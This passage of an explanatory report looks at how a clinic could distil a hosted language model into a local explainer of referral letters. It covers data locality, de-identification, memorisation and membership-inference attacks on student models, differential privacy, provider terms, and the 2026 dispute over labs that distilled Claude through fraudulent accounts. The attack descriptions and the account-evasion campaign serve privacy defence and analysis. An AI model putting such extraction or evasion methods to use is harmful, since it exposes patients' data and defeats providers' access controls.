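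However, the clinic can't check whether the provider keeps its promises, and the order changed the terms for some paying customers without their consent. With distillation, the clinic also entrusts less data to the provider under the same agreement, because it sends a few thousand letters once instead of several hundred a week for as long as it uses the hosted model. A clinic with a sound agreement and a simple task might reasonably use the hosted model, but not if its patients or regulator won't accept anyone outside the clinic reading the letters.

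### How local is "locally hosted"?

Studies differ on what counts as local. In *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025) asked models to decide from a patient's record whether the patient really had a disease. They state that patient data can't leave the institution's firewall and describe all four of their models as "locally hosted". But they used two of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, through Microsoft Azure, and ran the other two, both open-weight, on a machine rented from Amazon. Šuvalov's team, by contrast, said it could not share its Estonian medical records with third parties such as Azure.

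The clinic can therefore learn little from the word "local" in a paper. Asking who controls the machine and who holds the model is more useful.

| Where the model runs | Who controls the machine | Who holds the model | Who else handles the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop in the clinic | Clinic | Clinic | Nobody, unless someone steals it |
| Hospital server | Hospital | Hospital | The hospital's technicians and contractors |
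| Rented cloud machine with an open-weight model | Cloud company | Customer | Cloud company, under contract |
| Commercial model through a cloud account | Cloud company | Cloud company or model developer | Cloud company, under contract |

Only the set-ups in the top two rows are local, meaning that the data holder controls the hardware. The cloud set-ups depend on a contract, as any hosted service does, but they may still be lawful and secure, and some companies isolate a customer's account from the public internet. Renting a machine to run an open-weight model gives the customer more control, because the customer chooses the software, decides what to log and can delete the model.

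The more local set-ups have usually been slower or less accurate. In Schuemie and colleagues' development tests, GPT-4 took 102 minutes and the better open-weight model took 66 hours. The open-weight model correctly identified 90% of patients with the disease, compared with 87% for GPT-4, but it ruled out the disease in only 62% of those without it, compared with 84% for GPT-4.

The gap was smaller for a model run on a hospital's own hardware. *Deep sight* (Wiest, Ferber and colleagues, 2024) tested models on finding complications such as bleeding in 501 German endoscopy reports. The best local model, a version of Llama-2 with further training on German, found 89% of the complications and correctly cleared 93% of the other reports. GPT-4 scored 91% and 96%. The ordinary Llama-2 scored only 82% and 79%, probably because it had seen very little German. Before the experiment, the team removed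 any identifying details they found in the reports, a step that a hospital using only the local model could skip.

Stern, Goh and colleagues went further in *Natural Language Explanations for Suicide Risk Classification Using Large Language Models*, running compressed Llama-2 models without a graphics card. The models rated the suicide risk in Reddit posts and explained their ratings. The best one reached an F-score of only 0.41, barely above the 0.39 of a much smaller classifier. All these models are now old, and the local ones had not been distilled for their task. The compiler-error study showed that newer open-weight models can come close to a commercial one.

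### Ways to keep real letters out of training

Public text is the easiest training material to obtain. The MentaLLaMA and MentalGLM projects used social media posts. MentalGLM's student did less well on hospital patients' sentences than on posts, probably partly because it was trained on text unlike the real records. Public posts also raise privacy problems. People can find a post's author by searching for a quote from it, and those who wrote about their depression on a forum didn't agree to have their posts used to train a model. The clinic could instead ask patients for permission to use their letters, which is more ethical, though patients who agree may differ from those who refuse.

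De-identified text stays closer to the original records. Under HIPAA, a record stops being protected once someone removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, small geographic areas and most dates, provided the clinic doesn't know that what remains could identify the patient. Alternatively, a qualified expert can certify that the risk of recognising anyone is very small. Under the stricter GDPR, text still counts as personal data if someone could reasonably link it back to the person.

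In *LLM4Gov*, Marcacini, Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues included this step when distilling a model for Brazilian legal documents. A local Llama model with eight billion parameters replaced names, addresses and other identifying details with placeholders. An outside teacher then labelled the masked documents and explained each label, and the team trained a second copy of the local model on 1,984 of them. The trained student scored 0.788 on BERTScore for similarity to the teacher, against 0.756 for the untrained model. The gain is small, and it measures only how closely the student copied the teacher.

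Those scores don't measure the masking, which determines how private the method is. In the Stanford project described earlier, the best small model found 81% of the identifying details in medical notes. Suppose a letter contains ten identifying details and a program finds each one with that probability, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12, so about seven letters in eight would leave the clinic with at least one detail unmasked. Misses tend to cluster in difficult letters, so the real proportion is probably lower. Even at 99% per detail, about one letter in ten would still contain an unmasked detail, so a person would have to read each letter before it left.

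Masking can also delete information the model needs. *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* (Woo, Burkhart and colleagues, 2025) used de-identified hospital notes. De-identification seemed to have accidentally removed some patients' platelet counts. In one note, the model answered a medical question with the digits inside a redaction tag. In another, the software had mistaken part of a disease's name for a doctor's surname and deleted it, and the model still identified the disease as Churg-Strauss. That inference was harmless, but the same ability could let a model fill in a detail that someone meant to hide.

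### Asking for help without showing the letter

Replacing names may not be enough even when the program finds them all. *Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?* (Hartmann, Tran and colleagues, 2024) studied a small Google model on a user's device that got help from a much larger one without fine-tuning. The small model sent a disguised query, received eight worked examples, and read them before answering the original problem.

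The team tested three ways for the small model to disguise a problem: describing the kind of problem it had, inventing a new problem like it, or keeping the problem and replacing the names, numbers and places. To measure privacy, they counted the private details that remained in the query. They also gave an attacker one complete original and 100 disguised queries, one of which came from that original, and counted how often the attacker picked the right one. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The table shows results for school mathematics problems, with accuracy as a percentage of the large model's.

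| What the small model sent | Accuracy | Private details left in | Matched to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the problem | 36.7% | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| New, similar problems | 45.6% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| New problems, based on four originals together | 40.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Same problem with details replaced | 55.9% | 1.2% | 53.8% |

The small model scored 11.3% without help. Replacing details gave the best accuracy and left few of the original details, but the attacker could match more than half of the queries to their originals because each problem kept its structure and style. The descriptions were meant to be the most abstract disguise, but they leaked the most details because the small model often couldn't summarise a problem and repeated it at length instead.

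The matching test is a worst case, since the attacker has the whole original and can query the small model. A provider without the clinic's records would do much worse, but an insurer or a supplier of records software might well have the originals. How distinctive the text is also makes a large difference. When details were replaced in short commands to a digital assistant, accuracy was 94.6% and the attacker matched only 3.2% of queries. Referral letters tell a patient's story in order, so they are probably more like the mathematics problems.

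Basing each new text on several originals gave the strongest privacy. The clinic could likewise have a local model read a few real letters and write a new one that resembles them all, then send only the new letter to the teacher.

### Synthetic records

Šuvalov's team tested a version of this on a large scale. They trained GPT-2, a small and now very old model, on their own machines with about 10 million medical texts from 200,000 Estonians. The model then wrote 10,000 artificial notes about breast cancer patients. GPT-4 marked the drugs and procedures in these notes, and the team trained a 125-million-parameter student model on the marked notes.

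A model trained on real notes can reproduce them, so Šuvalov's team had to filter out copies. A common check looks for runs of 13 identical words, but it can miss a copy in which one word has changed. The team instead found the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps as in ROUGE-L, and divided its length by the length of the artificial text. If a real letter contains "The patient has had trouble swallowing for six weeks" and the artificial one has "difficulty" in place of "trouble", eight of the nine words match, which gives 8/9 = 0.89. To avoid counting words scattered across a long document, the method subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between matches.

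Only about 4,100 of the 10,000 artificial notes passed the filter. More than half were too close to something a doctor had written about a real patient, so the clinic shouldn't assume that artificial text is anonymous. The filter compares only wording, so a note that describes a real patient's rare disease, age and village in different words could still pass.

The student had an F-score of 0.69 for drugs and 0.38 for procedures on 300 real documents. Two medical experts who marked the same documents agreed at only 0.73 and 0.48, so the student was closer to the experts' level of agreement for drugs than for procedures. Šuvalov and colleagues cite English-language systems that were trained on human annotations and reached about 0.9 and 0.7. Adding more artificial notes stopped helping after 2,000 for drugs and 1,000 for procedures, perhaps because the notes were too alike.

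The teacher could also invent the letters from general knowledge, without using a local model that has read any records. No patient's data would leave, but the letters might lack the abbreviations, omissions and local habits of real ones. Staff who know those habits can describe them in the prompt.

### Bringing the teacher in-house

If the clinic runs an open-weight teacher on its own hardware, no outside company reads the letters in either phase. Woo and colleagues chose an open-weight teacher, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, partly because of providers' terms, which a later section covers. The model read 10,000 de-identified discharge summaries and wrote about 634,000 questions on them, each with an answer, the supporting passage and an explanation. The "synthetic data" in the paper's title are these questions and answers; the summaries came from real patients.

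The team used QLoRA to train student models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters, then tested them on two sets of questions. The first was a sample of 1,000 of the teacher's questions, with answers that people had checked. The second was 23 eligibility criteria for a drug trial, which people had applied to 100 real notes.

| Model | Teacher's questions, accuracy | Trial criteria, balanced accuracy |
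|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (teacher) | 76.1% | 88.7% |
| 8 billion, untrained | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 billion, trained | 89.1% | 93.5% |
| 3 billion, trained | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| 1 billion, trained | 71.2% | 78.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true cases found and the share of false cases ruled out. The eight-billion-parameter student beat its teacher on both tests, partly because its training included many questions that the note couldn't answer, and it learned to respond that the answer wasn't there. The first test favours the student because the test questions resemble the student's training data. The teacher did better on patient records from a different hospital group.

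On those outside records, students trained with the supporting passages and explanations did better than the untrained model, while a student trained without them did worse. So writing explanations can help a student answer, though the team scored only the answers, not the explanations.

The main cost is hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes up about 35 gigabytes, and the university cluster that ran the tests had eight high-end graphics cards in each machine. A clinic would need the teacher for only a few days, and a smaller teacher might do. But if the clinic rents a cloud machine, the letters leave the building. The remaining risk is that the student may have memorised some of the real patients' notes it trained on, a risk the next section covers. For a clinic that can borrow the hardware, running the teacher locally is still the best of the four options,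 because it doesn't depend on perfect masking or on a provider's promises.

### What the clinic takes on

With a hosted service, the provider installs security updates, watches for intruders and, under HIPAA, has to report them to the clinic. A clinic that runs its own server has to handle security itself, which includes watching for intruders, restricting logins, encrypting the disks, and updating the operating system and the software that runs the model. Laptops need particular care, because a thief who takes an unencrypted one gets every letter stored on it. HIPAA and the GDPR still apply in full, since they regulate what the clinic does with patient data wherever the machine is.

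The server can also create records that nobody planned for. If it logs each letter and explanation, the clinic has a second copy of its referrals, possibly with weaker protection than the first. Someone has to decide how long to keep those logs. A court can also order the clinic to preserve them, as one ordered OpenAI to do.

Nobody outside the clinic will notice if the explanations get worse. A provider can't update the downloaded model without warning, but the letters it explains will still change. A hospital might introduce a referral form that wasn't in the student's training data, and the student would go on writing fluent explanations of it, even if they were wrong. The clinic needs a nurse to read a random sample of explanations every month and someone with the authority to switch the model off.

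A small clinic with one part-time technician may do these jobs worse than a large provider. If so, local hosting could make theft more likely, even though fewer organisations hold the data. Blocking the server's internet access removes much of that danger, and is practical because the student can explain letters offline. The technician then has to bring in each update by hand, and someone has to check that this happens.

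## Can the small model leak the data it was trained on?

A language model can store parts of its training text, and someone who can query the model may be able to extract them. In distillation, the student may store the letters and explanations that the clinic trains it on. If the teacher learned from private records, traces of them may also reach the student through the teacher's explanations.

A clinic with a commercial teacher has more reason to worry about leaks from its own letters than from the teacher's training data, which probably doesn't include its patients. The student trains on explanations, and an explanation repeats facts from the letter, such as six weeks of trouble swallowing and a loss of seven kilograms. The student could therefore leak patients' records if the clinic ran an open-weight teacher on real letters, but not if staff invented all the letters.

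### Two attacks and how to score them

In *verbatim extraction*, an attacker with access to the model gives it the beginning of a record and lets it continue. Researchers usually count the records that the model continues word for word for a fixed length. That count misses diagnoses disclosed in different words and includes standard phrases that identify nobody. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) therefore also measures whether a model discloses sensitive diagnoses, separates details about one patient from shared wording, and varies the attack by what someone might plausibly know about the patient.

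In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. Membership can be sensitive in itself, because a letter used to train a cancer clinic's model is probably about a cancer patient. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, so the simplest attack is to calculate the model's loss on the record and guess "member" if the loss is below some threshold. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so stronger attacks compare this loss with the loss under a reference model that never trained on the record.

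One common score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of members identified as members and the share of non-members identified as non-members. If an attacker is given 100 letters from the training set and 100 others, flipping a coin gets half of each group right on average, and answering "member" every time gets all of the first group and none of the second. Both strategies score 50%, so an attack with that score does no better than guessing. Another score, the AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and 0.5 again means guessing.

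A score far below 50% also indicates a leak, since an attacker who is wrong 90% of the time can reverse every answer. A score near 50% can hide serious leaks. If the attack is certain about five of the 100 members and guesses the rest, it scores only 51.25%, but those five patients have lost their privacy. Researchers therefore also report what share of members an attack finds when it may wrongly label only 1% of non-members as members, a test on which random guessing would find 1%.

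Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured this risk for each patient in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. They trained 200 diagnostic models on random parts of each of seven clinical datasets, including X-rays and health records. Overall, attacks did little better than guessing, but in every dataset a small group of patients was highly exposed, and for some the attack succeeded almost every time. Patients from groups rare in the data were often overrepresented among the most exposed. These models classify patients, so the rates may differ for a model that writes explanations.

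### Does the teacher's private data reach the student?

In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on one half of a set of 11,000 instructions and replies and students on the other half, so no student saw the teachers' training data. They then ran seven membership attacks on students from six distillation techniques to try to identify which records the teachers were trained on. Most attacks had an AUC of about 0.9 against the teachers. Against the larger students, at least one attack reached 0.60 for every technique, and the highest AUC was 0.83. Smaller students leaked less about the teachers' data.

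Five of the six techniques need the teacher's probabilities. The sixth, sequence-level distillation, trains on text that the teacher writes, as the clinic does, and it leaked the most under strict scoring. In students from the OPT family, attacks allowed to wrongly flag 1% of non-members found 67% more members with this technique than with the others. Zhang and colleagues think the teacher's replies contain sentences from its private data, which the student then learns directly. Still, averaged over all the techniques, these attacks found only about 1.8% of members in the OPT students, compared with 1% for guessing.

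In extraction tests, the student reproduced as many tokens as the teacher for 11.35% of the samples. Membership attacks worked best on creative writing and brainstorming, while extraction worked best on classification and on questions about a supplied text. A clinic that runs only one kind of test could miss the other kind of leak.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues compared training on probabilities with training on sampled text more directly in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned a teacher of 12 billion parameters on a million web texts and then trained models of 1.4 billion parameters in three ways. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

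| Model | Texts memorised | Memorised by this model and the teacher, but not by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | – |
| Small model, ordinary fine-tuning on the web texts | 0.17% | – |
| Student, teacher's probabilities | 0.07% | 18 texts |
| Student, teacher's sampled text | 0.07% | 50 texts |

Both kinds of distillation cut memorisation by more than half, though the student trained on sampled text picked up more of what only the teacher had memorised. This is more reassuring about the teacher's data than about the clinic's letters. In the sampled-text experiment, the teacher saw the first 50 tokens and wrote its own continuation, which usually differed from the original, whereas the clinic's teacher sees the whole letter and is meant to repeat its facts. Borkar and colleagues also tested for memorisation of the original web texts, not of the teacher-written text used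 to train the sampled-text student.

Distillation doesn't always reduce memorisation. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found that student translation models trained on a teacher's output exactly reproduced 3.4% more of the original training translations than models of the same size trained on the originals. The students memorised 57% more by a measure of how much text an attacker could extract.

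Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, ran up to three attacks on each of 12 published teacher-student pairs and found no consistent difference between teachers and students. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and its three students, balanced accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. Cui and colleagues still conclude that students protect their training data less well. In one Llama pair, the texts that the attack classified correctly only with the student were all members of the training data, and those it classified correctly only with the teacher were all non-members. But an attack that labels more texts as members with the student would produce the same pattern, and the team's randomly chosen thresholds could have caused this.

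The study's results for the older BERT models are even harder to interpret. Some accuracies were as low as 0.06, and an attacker could get 0.94 by reversing the predictions. The members came from a collection of books and the non-members from a set of web instructions, so the attack may have detected the kind of text rather than membership. Several of the BERT students had also learned from the teacher's probabilities or internal states, so the study has little bearing on training with sampled explanations.

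A leak of the teacher's training data would matter if a hospital fine-tuned its own teacher on real records and then shared the student, or the teacher's output, with other clinics. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues showed in *The Canary's Echo* that an attacker who has only the synthetic text from a fine-tuned model can tell whether a record was in its training data significantly better than by guessing. Filtering out near-copies, as Šuvalov's team did with its artificial notes, therefore doesn't prove that the remaining text is safe.

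### Can someone recover the clinic's letters?

The clinic's training loss covers only the explanation, but the student can still link that explanation to a patient. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added an invented identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, to each real clinical case in a set. They trained models on these cases with the loss on the diagnosis alone, then asked for the diagnosis given only the identifier. Since each identifier appeared in one training example and had no medical meaning, a model could answer reliably only if it had memorised that patient. Some memorisation remained even when the team stopped training at the point where the models did best on new cases.

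Details that never appear in the explanation are harder to extract. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared only in the input. The attacker supplied the 50 tokens before a name and its first letter. A one-billion-parameter model completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but produced only 15 different names both times. An eight-billion-parameter model's correct completions fell from 83 to 48. Before fine-tuning, the models were probably guessing common names, so a count of extracted names means little without the count from before fine-tuning.

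The strongest membership attack targets *on-policy distillation*, a method that needs the teacher's probabilities. The student writes its own answers and learns from the probability the teacher gives each token. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied a version in which the teacher also sees a confidential reference answer that the student never sees. They trained five small models on each of three subjects (mathematics, medicine and programming) and tested each with 512 members and 512 non-members.

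The usual attack, which checks the student's loss on the reference answer, had an AUC of only 0.516 for one mathematics student. This is unsurprising, because training had not directly made that answer more likely. The team's own attack, Leaky, has the student write eight new answers for each record. Leaky then compares the probability the student gives each token with the highest probability given by any of eight reference models. The reference models trained without the record, so if the student gives a token a higher probability than all of them do, that is a sign that the record was in the student's training data.

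Leaky's AUC averaged 0.875 over the 15 student models, compared with 0.614 for the best other attack on each student. When the other attacks used the same newly written answers, the best averaged 0.826, so most of the improvement came from examining what the student writes instead of the recorded answer. For one medical student model, Leaky identified 74% of members while misclassifying 1% of non-members as members.

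Leaky assumes an attacker who has the whole record, the original model, the teacher, the training settings and similar data. An insurer or a referring hospital might hold the letters, but few would have the rest. Hiding the student's probabilities helps only partly, because a version of the attack that uses only the student's text still had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85. A clinic whose commercial teacher returns only text can't use the training method Leaky tested, but one with an open-weight teacher on its own server could. Lu and colleagues didn't test text-only methods such as GAD, which also train on the student's own attempts. A clinic that audits a student trained that way should score new explanations as well as the teacher's originals.

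### Defences and their cost

Removing names and record numbers from real letters, as described in the previous section, also makes the student less likely to leak patient data. If an identifier such as ZYRA-4927 isn't in the training set, nobody can prompt the student with it to retrieve a diagnosis. Removing duplicates takes almost no effort and should also help, because earlier research found that repeated text is more likely to be memorised. But in the discharge summaries, the number of times a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the attack recovered it.

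Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 texts that their student model had memorised and trained it again, and the new student memorised four. They could also predict almost perfectly which texts would be memorised, mainly from how well each text compresses, so a clinic could remove such texts before training. But text that compresses well is repetitive, and in letters that often means standard phrases. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* describes earlier findings that models memorise rare, unique text at much higher rates. The two results probably differ because exact reproduction of 50 tokens favours predictable text, while a village name or a rare diagnosis can identify someone in only a few tokens.

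Fewer passes over the data reduce leaks without hurting quality, up to a point. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising until about ten times the number of passes that gave the lowest loss on new data. The two passes that O'Neill's team recommended for quality are therefore sensible for privacy too. Larger datasets and smaller learning rates also helped. However, the best stopping point depends on the typical record, so a model may already have memorised unusual ones by then. In one test, 20 of 2,000 training examples contained a random number that the model could learn only by memorising it. The model memorised nearly all of them while its average loss still looked good. A clinic's model could memorise the record of a single patient with a very rare disease in the same way.

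*Differential privacy* gives a guarantee that covers unusual patients too. During training, the program limits how much each example can change the parameters and adds random noise to every update. The guarantee compares training with and without any one record:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The same limit holds if the two sides are swapped. "Result" means any set of possible trained models, δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε is the *privacy budget*. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the limit rises to nearly all members.

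In practice, attacks do much worse than the formula allows. Lu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student in three ways. For each, they measured how much accuracy improved on separate tests and what share of the training examples the Leaky attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of examples that weren't in the training data.

| Training | Gain, mathematics | Members found | Gain, medicine | Members found |
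|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +5.0 points | 41.8% | +4.0 points | 74.0% |
| LoRA | +2.5 | 9.8% | +2.5 | 26.8% |
| LoRA with differential privacy, ε ≈ 8 | +1.7 | 1.4% | +0.04 | 2.3% |

LoRA limits what a student model can store, so it leaks less training data than full fine-tuning, but it still leaks some. Differential privacy made the attack little better than guessing, but in medicine it also removed all the benefit of training.

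Differential privacy seems to lower quality more when there is little training data. With ε = 6, Szep and colleagues' score for follow-up plans fell only from 0.715 to 0.699. On a separate task with 2,553 pathology reports, the F-score for extracting information fell from 0.862 to 0.551. A clinic with a few thousand letters is closer to the second case. People did not rate explanations in any of these experiments, so the effect on explanation quality is unknown. But a student model that gets this much worse at simpler tasks is unlikely to explain well.

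The guarantee usually covers a single record, not all of a patient's records. Knolle and colleagues found that at ε = 1, attacks on some patients with several records exceeded the limit for a single record. The clinic would have the same problem if it trained on two explanations of each letter, so it should calculate the guarantee per patient.

A cheaper but less certain defence is the penalty that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose. They split the data in half, train a reference model on one half, and train the student on the other. Each token's *advantage* is

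advantage = log(student's probability) − log(reference model's probability)

and training penalises any positive advantage. If both models give "weight loss" a probability of 0.3, the advantage is zero, because letters in both halves taught it. If the student gives a village name 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the advantage is about 6, and the penalty pushes the probability down. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of accuracy, while differential privacy gave up most of what training had gained. The student learns from only half of the letters, though, and nobody has tested the method against an attacker who adapts to it.

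The last defence is to protect the student's parameters as the clinic protects the letters, which doesn't reduce the model's quality. The clinic should secure the server, restrict who can query the model, and not publish the student or lend it to another clinic. Szep and colleagues kept their own fine-tuned models inside the hospital. The student still contains whatever it has stored, so a thief who copies the file can attack it without time pressure, but this is the most practical protection for a student that only a few staff use.

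Before relying on any of this, the clinic can plant a few dozen invented patients with distinctive details in the training set, then try to extract them after training. Researchers call these *canaries*. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that the number of canaries, when they appear in training and how well the surrounding text predicts them can all affect how much a model memorises. The invented patients should therefore look like real ones, with details in the same places. The clinic should also keep a second set of invented patients out of training to measure how often the student guesses such details by chance.

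## Do providers allow training on their models' explanations?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict what customers may train on their models' output. The restrictions mostly concern models that "compete" with the provider's own, and none of the three companies states plainly whether a small model that writes explanations and runs only inside a clinic would count as competing.

### What the terms forbid

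The table gives the central clause from OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

| Provider | Date of text | What customers may not do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 May 2025 | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" |
| Anthropic | 17 June 2025 | use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" |
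| Google | 2025 | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" |

Providers often revise their terms. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such changes, lists a newer OpenAI business agreement in force since 1 January 2026, so a clinic should check that version before relying on details of the older one. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's current terms for individual users still ban using output to develop competing models.

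A provider could argue that a student model competes with its service by replacing it, even if only one customer uses the model. A clinic that uses a student model to explain its own referral letters doesn't sell the explanations, so it isn't a competitor in the ordinary sense. But without the model, it might have paid the provider for several hundred explanations a week.

OpenAI's agreement gives some support to this broader reading. It has a "Permitted Exception" for models mainly intended to "categorize, classify, or organize data", provided the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. OpenAI may therefore think that in-house models can compete, since otherwise an unsold classifier wouldn't need an exception. A student model that only marks letters as urgent or routine would fit the exception, but one that also writes explanations probably wouldn't, unless the clinic could show that the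 explanations were a minor addition. OpenAI also signs a healthcare addendum with customers who process patient records, so it could claim to serve the same market.

Anthropic has published more guidance, but it is hard to reconcile. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* first requires written permission to train any model, then allows customers to train models that don't compete with Anthropic's, such as summarisation and information extraction tools. The prohibited uses include general chatbots, models for "open-ended text generation", and "using Outputs as training targets". The clinic's student model resembles a summarisation tool, and two sentences in a fixed format are hardly open-ended. But distillation by definition uses the teacher's outputs as training targets, as would any summarisation tool trained on Claude's summaries. The ban on training targets may apply only to competing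 models, since the list follows a sentence about competition. The clinic should ask Anthropic for written permission, describing the single task and promising not to distribute the student.

Google's clause is the narrowest of the three. Its examples of services a model may not compete with are the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, which are developer platforms and very different from a clinic's explainer. Google also forbids attempts to "extract or replicate" its models, but copying how Gemini explains one kind of letter is far less than replicating Gemini. The greater obstacle for a clinic is that the same terms ban clinical use, according to ConductAtlas. It is unclear whether that ban covers writing explanations of invented letters. Collecting the explanations through an ordinary Google account would also be a problem, because Google's general terms, as ConductAtlas summarises them, forbid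 using AI-generated content to develop other machine-learning models.

A clinic that misjudges what the terms allow faces limited penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic can suspend its account, which matters most if the clinic uses the account for other work. Both contracts generally cap damages at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, although OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Both also let the provider seek a court order that might require the clinic to stop using the student model. Courts sometimes interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but Anthropic's terms rule this out by treating neither side as the drafter.

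### Who owns the explanations?

OpenAI and Anthropic both assign ownership of the output to the customer, but a clinic that generated the explanations itself is still bound by the terms it accepted on how to use them. Ownership could matter for a clinic that downloads explanations someone else generated. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that OpenAI's restriction binds only the account holder, so the holder may publish the output under an open licence and others may train on it.

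OpenAI's business agreement partly supports the position of Hartford, who develops open models. It defines output as responses to the customer's own input and excludes responses generated for other users. Anthropic's terms are harder to avoid because they also forbid customers to support someone else's attempt to train a competing model. A customer who published Claude's explanations for that purpose could be in breach, even if the person who downloaded them was not.

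### Researchers read the terms differently

Many of the projects described earlier trained students on output from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Lee Solano's team used GPT-4.1 to teach models that explain programming errors, Preply runs a student of GPT-5.4 in its commercial product, and DeShong's team trained on text from Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these projects may have had the provider's permission.

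Woo and colleagues ran an open-weight teacher on hospital discharge summaries. They considered it "critical" to use an open model even as the teacher, because deploying a model trained on GPT-4's outputs was "likely against" OpenAI's terms. They mention another clinical project that had done so to match patients to trials. Their reading was stricter than the wording requires, since many of their questions had yes-or-no answers and a model that only sorts notes might have qualified for the exception. A hospital's lawyers may still prefer an open teacher because it avoids a dispute over what "primarily intended" means.

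### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the laboratories reached it through resellers.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
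|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, coding, computer use |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading against rubrics |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories using internet addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This evidence comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of it. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to members of Congress (Defense One, 2026).

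*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) included no reply from the three laboratories and reported that Anthropic hadn't announced a lawsuit. It also reported public scepticism, with critics pointing out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a case in which authors accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its models. A separate case concerned its collection of text from Reddit. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai treats the dispute as a sign of American unease about China's progress, particularly its open models.

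Critics fairly point out that a company that trained on other people's writing without asking has less moral standing to object when others train on its model's writing. But using false accounts is a separate wrong, and a clinic that accepted a provider's contract is bound by it however the provider got its own training data.

The conduct Anthropic describes differs from research more clearly in its fake accounts, evasion of regional limits and aim of building a rival general model than in its number of requests. Yang's team collected 105,000 examples from ChatGPT for MentaLLaMA, and Ye's team collected 200,000 responses from GPT-5-Chat, more than the figure for DeepSeek. Anthropic itself calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method".

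### What governments have done

The White House's science and technology office sent federal agencies a memorandum about distillation, known as NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. As quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" by foreign entities based mainly in China. It commits the government to share information with American AI companies, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. It does not name any company or create an offence. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by IAPS, a think tank that supports intervention, calls for specific accountability mechanisms and a link to controls on advanced chips.

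A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, goes further. It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign entities that have carried out extraction attacks and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts. Officials would publish a list of attackers and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The president could also freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

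Enforcement has been slower than the announcements. By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Pressure increased in November, mostly through limits on computing. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

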